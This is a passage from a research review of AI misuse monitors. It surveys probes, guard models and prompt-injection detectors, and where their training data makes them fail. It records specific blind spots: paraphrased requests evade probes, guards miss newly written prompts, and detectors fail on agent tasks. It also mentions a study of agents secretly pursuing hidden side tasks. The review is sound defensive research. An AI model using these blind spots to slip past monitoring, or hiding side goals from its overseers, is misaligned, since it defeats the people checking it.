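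Mixed training also had the advantage of using the same sources as the test. The team kept related conversations together when it divided the data, so near-copies should not have leaked from training into testing, but the mixed-trained probe could still learn patterns specific to one product or group of users. This benefits a company that can train on its own traffic. The result is weaker evidence that one company's traffic would help a monitor on another company's system, and Alfano and colleagues describe transfer to other deployed systems as an open question.

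Another overlap favors campaign-only training. Some of the campaign's starting scenarios came from Gray Swan and Handshake, which also supplied the vendor test conversations. A campaign invented entirely by a language model might have done worse than 43%.

### A judge that marks its own lessons

The same automated workflow labelled the training, validation and test conversations, so every detection rate measures agreement with that workflow. If the workflow consistently misjudges some kind of activity in deployment data, a probe trained on that data can learn the mistake and score higher for repeating it. The campaign-only probe has less chance to learn the same mistake. Some of the 26-point gain could therefore come from learning the workflow's mistakes, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

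The researchers found signs that the workflow had labelled some harmful passages as harmless. At the looser setting, the finished probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of passages in wholly harmless conversations. When the team read the flagged passages from harmful conversations, many appeared to be harmful. The probe's real false-alarm rate on passages may therefore be lower than the published one.

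That check could not reveal harm that both the workflow and the probe had missed, because the team read only passages the probe had flagged. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a much smaller test, but government specialists had at least checked its results against the expected labels. The paper on the Iris probe reports no agreement rate between its labeller and human experts. An expert review of a few hundred deployment passages, including unflagged ones, would make the main result much more convincing.

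The shared labels also affect the abstract's comparison of the probe with prompted classifiers. At the looser setting, the Iris probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model prompted with a written policy, detected 72.7%. (The probe's detection rate on deployment conversations is also 72.7%, by coincidence.) Unlike Kimi K3, the probe was trained on a million of the workflow's verdicts. Over whole conversations, the detection rates were much closer, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3.

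### Tests with other people's data

The probe no longer had a clear lead on CyberSecEval, a public test suite from Meta. The team used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about security, all single prompts. At the strict setting, the probe detected 67.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 detected 57.6% and wrongly flagged 0.13%.

The probe had the highest ordinary AUROC on these requests, 0.962, but all three prompted classifiers in the comparison had a higher partial AUROC. Converting partial AUROC as before gives an average detection rate, at false-alarm rates up to 10%, of about 75% for the probe and between 77% and 80% for the classifiers. The differences are modest, but they put the probe last in the range of thresholds that matters to an operator. Two possible reasons are that CyberSecEval has its own labels and that the probe trained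 mostly on long agent sessions.

The probe raised far fewer false alarms on ordinary programming work than on deployment conversations. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which real programmers used coding agents, it flagged three of the 3,217 harmless sessions (0.09%) at the strict setting and 18 (0.56%) at the looser one. At the looser setting, it had flagged 6.93% of harmless deployment conversations. The deployment set therefore probably contains many harmless conversations that look like attacks, and operators of a service used mainly by security professionals should expect a higher false alarm rate than the one on SWE-chat.

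The last outside test used recorded attacks by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. At the looser setting, the probe flagged all but 87 of those successes by the end of Beam's reply, which would cut the success rate to 0.56%. But the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. Shade also received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Since Gray Swan supplied some of the training data, its attacks may have resembled that data more than an unrelated attacker's would.

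Every probe in these outside tests was trained on the full mixture. Alfano and colleagues report no outside results for probes trained only on campaign data, so the evidence that adding deployment and vendor data improves detection comes entirely from test conversations from the same sources as the added data.

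## What classifiers learn from public collections of harmful prompts

Alfano and colleagues could train their probe on conversations from a deployed system, but most researchers have no such data, so they combine harmful prompts from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench with harmless text from other sources. Classifiers trained this way often label more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections correctly. They do much worse on prompts from other collections, and some miss nearly all of the harmful ones.

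### Older filters and real users

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter OpenAI built for hateful, sexual and violent text. It reports that models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's production traffic, which was usually much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia text in those datasets.

The team scored its filters by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so false alarms lower this score more than they lower the AUROC when harmful text is rare. For hateful text in production traffic, a filter trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples aimed at hateful text raised the score to 0.551, and then adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.843. The last filter had the most data, but the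 production examples brought about twice the gain of a similar number of synthetic ones.

One of OpenAI's models gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", a shortcut it probably learned because many of the hateful examples in its training data were short tweets.

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 prompts that users had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and tested existing filters on them. About 7% of the prompts were toxic. At the suggested settings, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Perspective, a widely used filter for online comments, caught 2.7%. Most of their flags were correct, and lower thresholds would have caught more, but the suggested settings missed too many toxic prompts to be useful.

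Lin and colleagues also trained a small language model on six older toxicity datasets combined. It caught 37.2% of the toxic prompts and only 5.1% of the jailbreaks. The same model trained on half of the Vicuna prompts caught 68.7% of the toxic prompts and 83.5% of the jailbreaks in the other half, though it had some advantage because the same annotators had labelled both halves. Among the older datasets, the one made of conversations with earlier chatbots worked best. It seemed to work better alone than with the other five added, although its results varied a lot between training runs.

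### Holding out a whole dataset

Classifiers learn shortcuts most easily when every prompt from a source has the same label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and merged two very similar ones for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. The largest all-malicious dataset consists of attempts to extract a password, and every prompt in it begins with the same instructions telling the model to keep the password secret. A classifier can learn to flag those instructions and ignore the attempt that follows.

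Based on the published counts, a classifier that used only each prompt's source dataset, and gave the prompt that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time. If it ranked prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset, its AUROC would be about 0.97.

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't prevent this. It splits the pool at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on 16 datasets, tests on the 17th, and repeats this until each dataset has been the test set. The classifiers were simple probes on four models.

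| Monitored model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four probes performed almost identically in cross-validation, but two of them did much worse than the others on unfamiliar data. The held-out figures pool scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so differences in scale between them could explain part of the drop, but are unlikely to explain all of it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, scored each held-out dataset separately against a shared set of harmless prompts, and the Llama probe still had AUROCs of only 0.80 to 0.83 on three of the datasets.

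Detection rates also varied widely between datasets and models, in ways that no one could have inferred from the averages or the cross-validation scores. With a fixed threshold, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist mainly of direct harmful requests and each was in the training data when the other was held out. It detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on AI agents, while the same kind of probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

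Most of the pool does not closely resemble the misuse that worries AI companies. More than half of the malicious examples are prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other text for an AI agent to follow. AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain plain harmful requests, together provide only 920 of about 49,000 malicious prompts. When Fomin held out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so a probe trained on many other attacks missed more than half of these requests.

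### Why the shortcuts are hard to remove

Fomin then trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations, which the main probe also used, and 96.6% of the time using sparse features, which re-encode the activations as a long list of mostly zero values. The raw activations therefore contained information about a prompt's source, but the main probe may not have used it.

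To find out which features the probe's verdicts depended on, he measured how each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing:

retention of feature j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of w_j(without i) ÷ w_j(with all datasets)

A value near 1 means the feature predicts harm whichever datasets the probe trains on, while a value near or below zero means its link to harm depends on a particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) fell below 0.5 on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable cutoffs would give a Llama share between 14% and 56%.

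Deleting the 14 features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The collections also contain different kinds of attack and may use different definitions of harmful, and either difference would lower the score on a held-out dataset even without shortcuts.

He also tried seven remedies, including giving some datasets more weight, training the probe so that nobody could recover the source from its features, and removing the directions in the activations that best identified the source. The best remedy improved accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the source directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points overall, but raised it by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another.

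These results make sense if some of the information that identifies a dataset is also evidence of harm. For example, a password-theft dataset is recognizable partly because its prompts are about stealing passwords. Removing everything that identifies the source would then also remove some of the evidence the probe uses to detect harm, and an adjustment that relies only on dataset labels can't separate that evidence from the rest.

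David and Fomin got better results by changing the input. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and read the activations there. On held-out datasets, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". They do not claim that this closes the gap or shows that the probe now detects harm itself.

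### Harmless requests with harmful grammar

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what such probes respond to. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection, using at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two collections. A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was mostly above 95%, so a classifier can do well on this test with little understanding of harm.

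The probes missed most of the harmful prompts in other collections. Those trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTails and everyday instructions from Alpaca detected between 10.5% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts, depending on the model, and between 12.1% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts. When ForbiddenQuestions replaced BeaverTails in training, the probes detected at most 7.5% of HarmBench prompts and 15.2% of AdvBench prompts.

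One probe, on Gemma-3-27B, flagged none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but 10% of a new set of harmless instructions. That is worse than guessing, and it suggests that the probe had learned a cue that was more common in the harmless instructions than in HarmBench. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions, so the probe may have learned to flag questions.

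For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a weapon became one about making bread. These sanitized prompts count as harmless, so low accuracy on them means false alarms. GPT-4o then paraphrased them so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals. The table shows results for probes whose harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published accuracies. (A caption in the paper says accuracy on the sanitized prompts stayed high, but the numbers it describes and the main text contradict it.)

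| Monitored model | Harmful collection | Accuracy on ordinary test | Twins wrongly flagged | Paraphrased twins wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
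| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Across the study's collections, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the twins. The twins and their paraphrases have the same harmless content, so the difference between the last two columns must come from the wording. The probes responded more to the form of a request than to its content. They also responded to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process.

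In the twin experiment, Wang and colleagues trained probes on undisguised harmful prompts and tested them on sanitized ones. They did not test the reverse, which is what a company does when it builds a monitor from sanitized prompts. If a probe can hardly distinguish a twin from its original, one trained to flag twins might well flag the originals too, but it would also flag any innocent request phrased the same way. They also did not paraphrase the harmful originals to see whether the probes would miss the new versions. Karne's finding that every monitor flagged fewer requests when the wording became less explicit suggests that the probes would miss many of them.

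The test was also unusually hard for the probes. The published rates don't fit with testing only on the held-out fifth of each collection, so many of the twins were probably near-copies of prompts the probes had been trained to classify as harmful. Some twins may also have been odd, since GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words.

Wang and colleagues also prompted the language models to judge the original prompts, and the models classified at least 96.5% of them correctly. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. That may be right, but they report no results for prompted models on the twins, where the comparison would have been most informative.

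### Adding the missing negatives

These probes may have failed because of their training data rather than a flaw in probes generally. They trained on a few hundred prompts, and none of the harmless ones resembled an attack, so a probe could label almost all of them correctly from their form alone. Wang and colleagues also tried a more complex classifier, a small neural network, but it did just as badly on the twins.

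More varied training data seems to help. Both studies built probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues' better probe, trained on two collections, detected 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. Fomin's, trained on 16, detected 90.8% and 42.8%. The comparison is rough because the thresholds and classifiers differed, and because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and Fomin always trained on one when testing on the other. Fomin's results also show that variety didn't close the gap.

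*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. Earlier researchers had trained injection probes on recorded attacks against AI agents, taking the harmless examples from other points in the same conversations. The attacks came at predictable moments and made the text longer. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length, without access to the words or the model, had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on new tasks in applications it had been trained on.

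Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of hard negative to the training data: the same point in the same conversation without the attack, and harmless notices in the attack's distinctive format. They also added attacks without that format. The table gives the median percentage flagged across six models, with the same type of classifier throughout. The "new" applications were absent from the probe's training data.

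| Test case | Familiar, standard data | Familiar, negatives added | New, standard data | New, negatives added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, no attack | 59 | 17 | 39 | 6 |
| Harmless notice in attack format | 95 | 11 | 81 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 81 | 33 | 58 | 15 |
| Attack without the format | 97 | 96 | 89 | 58 |

In familiar applications, this nearly solves the problem of the sanitized twins. False alarms on formatted notices, their nearest equivalent, fell from 95% to 11%, and the probe caught about as many attacks as before. The third row is also encouraging, because no probe had trained on harmless instructions to people, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting.

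The remedy worked less well in new applications, where the probe missed 42% of the unformatted attacks at its default threshold. It was still better than the standard probe at scoring unformatted attacks above harmless text, so a different threshold would catch some of those it missed. The number of attacks it caught varied widely between models.

Each kind of negative example also fixed mainly the shortcut it was designed for. Adding only conversations without attacks left false alarms on formatted notices at 89%, while adding only the notices cut them to 12%. Engineers therefore have to suspect a shortcut before they can remove it. OpenAI did this by hand in 2022, when its filter was giving high hate scores to text that only mentioned a racial group. The team wrote matching sentences that applied the same insults to people and to objects such as blankets. These were the synthetic examples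 that raised the filter's score for detecting hate to 0.551.

### Larger guard models and unseen prompts

Guard models are text classifiers that companies release for others to use. They are far larger than these probes and are trained on far more data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of the most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Every guard with published figures for both sets did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

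These accuracy figures make the problem look more general than it is. As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. By the paper's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. The published rates are enough to estimate a range for the share of harmful prompts detected.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful detected, public | Harmful detected, new |
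|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The two strongest guards detected a much smaller share of the new prompts than of the old ones. The other two, including LlamaGuard, detected about the same share of both, so LlamaGuard's 26-point loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts.

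Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts but says he cannot prove it. The new prompts also differed in kind, since he wrote them himself, mostly as professional or research questions with no openly harmful wording. One example is a question about what protects against social engineering, which is manipulating people into giving up access or information. A guard that allows this question is arguably right. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the intent gap applies here too, and a low detection rate on such prompts may reflect problems with the labels as much as with the guard.

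*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on an unseen test. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization, but the detector probably failed because it was built for a different task. ProtectAI designed it to find prompt injections, and the unseen test consisted of direct requests, half of them harmful. Fomin found that the same detector caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks in his pool but none of the direct harmful requests.

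Detectors trained on synthetic data have also failed in more realistic settings. Attention Tracker flags a likely injection when the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to the accompanying data. Its designers calibrated it on examples written by GPT-4. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.97 on short, single-turn prompts, 0.89 on attacks hidden in emails, and 0.57 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with long outputs from software tools. The AgentDojo result is barely better than guessing, but it rests on only 51 examples.

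Better-matched training data solved only part of the problem. When Kawasaki and Lee recalibrated Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, its AUROC rose only to 0.62. Their version, which gives a separate weight to each of the model's attention heads, went from 0.62 with synthetic training data to 0.94 with AgentDojo data. Attention Tracker keeps only the heads that attend less to the user's instruction during an attack. In the model they examined most closely, about 42% of the heads attended more to the instruction during AgentDojo attacks, so the original method discarded much of the evidence in the new data.

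## Where synthetic training data has transferred well

Some monitors trained on synthetic text have also worked on text from other sources. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes only on messages written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then tested them on six outside datasets, five of them written by people. The probes ranked most of the conversations correctly.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

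These probes look for "high-stakes" conversations, where the text suggests that what the AI model says or does could have serious consequences. This category is much wider than misuse and can include a request for medical advice or a surgeon's notes on a heart operation.

GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations in the same field with the same sort of people. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste, and another teacher is losing volunteers for a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and in various tones, lengths and styles. The final training set had about 8,000 messages.

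When the team simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, particular words were too closely tied to each label. They therefore trained a simple classifier that only counts words, then removed the messages dominated by the words it relied on. "Crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes, "whiskers" presumably because many of the trivial situations involved pets. The filter did not fully solve the problem, since the finished probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit and stopped flagging it when the team deleted "emergency". But the probe did far better than word counting on the outside datasets, so it had learned more than which words signal high stakes.

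The best probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on synthetic test messages and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. The chance of it ranking a random low-stakes conversation above a random high-stakes one therefore rose from under 1% to about 8%. That is still a good result, comparable to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probe also handled medical reports averaging 784 tokens, although its training messages averaged only 99. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, it detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

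The outside tests were easier than real monitoring in some ways. None used traffic from a deployed service, and the team removed conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so the probe could do well by learning to predict GPT-4o's labels, even if those labels were wrong. To check the labels, the team had two people rate each of 20 conversations per dataset. The raters agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, which suggests that the labels were about as good as a person's.

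The team used no examples from two of the six datasets during development. On one of them, Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts people wrote to elicit harmful replies, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and beat every language model except the largest. On the other, a set of social media posts about mental health, it did worse than every language model. It wrongly flagged short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?"

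The synthetic-trained probe improved a lot after further training on a few examples from the same datasets as the tests. Just 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, raised its average score, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted language model. Starting from synthetic data also worked better than training only on examples from those datasets, even 256 of them. This may be the study's most useful result for a company with a few confirmed cases of misuse, although even 16 confirmed requests for help with a weapon could be hard to find.

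### How many examples, and of how many kinds

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following. For high-stakes situations, Checkervarty used four of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets. A reply counted as harmful if following it could plausibly injure someone, including financially or psychologically. For instruction following, the probe had to tell whether a reply did what the user asked. Failures included needless refusals, answers to an earlier question and contradictions of a document the user had supplied.

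Each concept had four to six kinds of test conversation, 14 in all. Four language models wrote training examples, either from a general description of the concept or from a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these examples and fitted a curve to the scores:

A(n) = L + (U − L) ÷ (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, k sets how steeply it rises, and m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median m was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following.

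Instruction following might need more examples because each kind of failure is harder to learn, or because learning one kind does not help with the others. Checkervarty separated these explanations by training probes on a single kind of conversation. The probes needed similar numbers of examples for all three concepts when tested on that same kind, with a median m of 7 to 11 for generated examples and 9 to 17 for real ones. The three concepts differed much more when the probes were tested on other kinds. In the table, "real" examples come from existing datasets, some of which contain text by language models. The first two rows are averages over the four generators, calculated from the published scores.

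| AUROC | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 examples, general prompt | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 590 examples, detailed prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| One generated kind, tested on other generated kinds | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| One real kind, tested on other real kinds | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| One generated kind, tested on the evaluation sets | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

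A probe trained to recognize high-stakes medical reports can also recognize high-stakes chatbot conversations, but one trained to detect needless refusals does poorly at detecting answers that contradict a document. Checkervarty therefore concludes that the amount of data a probe needs depends on coverage, meaning how far examples of one kind can substitute for examples of the others, rather than on how difficult each kind is.

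When all kinds were mixed together, instruction following needed about ten times as many examples as the other concepts (a gap of 0.99 on a base-10 log scale). With one kind at a time, it needed about 1.6 times as many (a gap of 0.21). Coverage therefore accounts for 79% of the log-scale gap (1 − 0.21/0.99), and for 66% with real examples. This conclusion rests on only three concepts, and many of the individual curves fit loosely.

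Checkervarty also offers a rule for budgeting. If a concept has K kinds and a probe trained on one kind scores T on the others, the mixed set needs roughly this many times the examples that a single kind needs:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

T and R are both 1 if the kinds are interchangeable. If one kind gives no information about another, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For instruction following, which has six kinds, the real examples give R = 1 + 10 × 0.41, or 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The generated examples give 3.0, about half the measured 6.3, because generated kinds resemble one another more than real ones do. The high-stakes probes in the last row of the table show the same problem, scoring 0.98 within the generated data but only 0.80 on the evaluation sets.

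Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of real conversation, and these probes scored 0.87, 0.74 and 0.63 on the evaluation sets. Probes trained on one kind of generated conversation did much worse only on high-stakes situations, and scored within 0.03 of the probes trained on real conversations on the other two concepts. For those two concepts, leaving out a relevant kind of conversation mattered far more than using artificial examples.

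For harmful replies, probes trained on 590 generated examples did worst on the test set closest to misuse, which combines ordinary chatbot conversations with some of the most harmful exchanges from a red-teaming project. They averaged 0.74 on this set and between 0.93 and 0.97 on the other three. Training on real examples of the same kind brought the score on this set close to 1, but the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so those probes may have learned to tell the collections apart rather than to detect harm. Some of the labels are also doubtful.

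Better descriptions of the target seem to help. Claude Opus 5 read the files for this test set and wrote five new prompts for the generator, which raised the expected score to between 0.87 and 0.92. However, those files included the test conversations, which a company preparing for unseen misuse would not have. Filtering telltale words out of the data made no measurable difference, and automated red teaming raised scores for harmful replies by less than 0.01.

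### Replies the monitored model did not write

Probes have an extra difficulty when they are trained on "off-policy" replies, which are replies the monitored model did not produce. A model's activations while it reads someone else's lie may differ from its activations when it lies itself.

According to Checkervarty, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* that the way researchers produce the replies in the training data matters much more for some behaviors than for others. It matters most for behaviors that depend on the intent behind a reply and not on its surface form, such as deception, since the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. They also concluded that closing the gap between one domain and another may take much more diverse training data.

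*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that diverse data can work. The team collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Most of the transcripts were existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The researchers describe the collection as largely artificial, and most of the models they monitored had written none of it.

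Probes trained on short, artificial exchanges transferred well to long sessions that the monitored model produced itself. In these sessions, AI agents did a legitimate task while secretly pursuing another. In one set of simulated workplaces, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, with the largest Qwen model as the agent, the best probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a prompted Kimi K3 did.

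The test setup made the probes' job somewhat easier. After each step, the team inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" answers. One set of tests needed a more specific question about hidden side tasks to avoid false alarms. The agents were also following instructions to pursue the hidden tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms could be a problem in realistic use.

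Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving with more data and showed no sign of leveling off at 153,000 transcripts, whereas Checkervarty's high-stakes probes gained little after about 170 examples. The two results are compatible because the setups differed. Checkervarty used a simple linear probe and described the test conversations to the generator. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on data very unlike their training data and included larger probes, which can learn more from additional examples.

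The off-policy problem is probably less serious for a misuse monitor that reads only users' requests, because the monitored model never writes those, in training or in use. The problem matters more when a probe also reads the replies, especially if the training replies come from a model without safety training and the monitored model would normally refuse.

### Steering a model to write bad examples

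Models with safety training are reluctant to produce the bad replies that a classifier needs to learn from. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tried to get around this by changing the model's activations while it writes:

h_new = h + λv

Here h is the list of activations at a given layer and v is a direction associated with the unwanted behavior. In the simplest version, v is the average activation for examples of the behavior minus the average for examples without it. A larger λ pushes the model harder in that direction.

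The team replaced the bad examples in four existing training sets with steered replies, trained a classifier on each set, and tested it on the original test data. They then repeated this using replies from a model prompted to misbehave. Unfaithfulness here means making claims that a supplied document does not support, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The table gives AUROCs, and the last column shows how many of 28 steering setups beat prompting.

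| Behavior | Original examples | Prompted replies | Best steered replies | Setups that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 |

Steering clearly helped with unfaithfulness, where it closed about half the gap between prompted and original examples. The evidence for sycophancy is weaker because the comparison favors steering, setting the best of 28 steering attempts against a single prompting attempt. Steering and prompting differed negligibly for hallucination, and steering did worse for toxicity. No synthetic source matched the original examples for any of the four behaviors.

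Pushing harder for a behavior produced replies that showed it more strongly but were usually less coherent and less diverse. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the setups that produced the behavior most strongly tended to yield worse classifiers. Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a setup by the harmonic mean of its scores for how well the replies show the behavior, how coherent they are and how diverse they are. A harmonic mean is low if any score is low, so extreme sycophancy can't make up for repetitive replies.

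Adding a measure of diversity improved predictions of the classifier's AUROC only modestly. For unfaithfulness, the harmonic mean of the other two scores had almost no correlation with AUROC (−0.05). Including diversity raised the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.27, which is still weak with 28 setups. For sycophancy, it hardly changed the correlation. When the team steered only one layer of the model, the three-part score correlated much more strongly with AUROC (at least 0.62), but this result doesn't show how much diversity contributed.

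Deshpande and colleagues want developers to validate classifiers trained on steered replies on "an independent corpus of real harmful content" before using them. Steering can make replies repetitive or change their length, and a classifier could learn these side effects instead of the harm. That classifier would still pass a test on synthetic data from the same process, because the test data would have the same side effects. Steering also requires real examples at the start. For each behavior, the team used 456 labelled examples, half of them bad, to find the steering direction and choose the settings.

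### From these concepts to weapons requests

Transfer was best in these studies when the training data covered many kinds of conversation, or when one kind was representative of the rest. Transfer also improved when the generator had a good description of the target data or the researchers could add a few target examples. A company building a weapons monitor can make its training data broad, but it may have neither a good description of real requests nor examples to add.

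None of the successful tests used real requests for help with a weapon, so applying their results to such requests is an inference. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, come closest to testing that inference. They trained language models to classify synthetic conversations about cyberattacks, then had the models judge whether AI agents had taken dangerous actions that nobody requested. This training improved the models' performance 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. Synthetic conversations about chemical weapons helped less, so training on a related subject is not always a good substitute for training on the task itself.

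Martin and Roger also found that a model trained only to recognize cyberattacks started flagging conversations about chemical harm. These were false alarms, because the instructions had asked only about cyberattacks, and further training on general instructions largely corrected the mistake. The result gives some hope that a general ability to recognize harm will carry over to weapons, but the chemical conversations were probably synthetic too.

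It is hard to know which of Checkervarty's concepts weapons requests resemble most. If a monitor only has to recognize the subject, they may be like high-stakes situations, where training on one kind of example transferred well to the others. But a useful monitor must also distinguish dangerous questions from legitimate ones on the same subject. Checkervarty's tests of instruction following, and most of those for harmful replies, require a similar distinction, because the good and bad examples answer the same user message and cannot be told apart by subject. Transfer between kinds of example was weaker on both. Reflection AI's cyber probe also had to separate attackers from defenders who do similar work, and it lost much of its accuracy outside its synthetic campaign. Alfano and colleagues do not assume that their results will carry over to biological weapons, and say that a probe for those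 will need its own training data, policies and evaluations.

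## What withholding dangerous examples protects and what it costs

If a monitor for biological weapons needs its own training data, somebody has to write that data, store it and decide who may read it. A realistic collection of dangerous requests could help the people the monitor is meant to stop. That is the usual reason for sanitizing the collection or keeping it secret, but either choice makes it harder to find out whether the monitor works.

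### What a thief could learn from the questions

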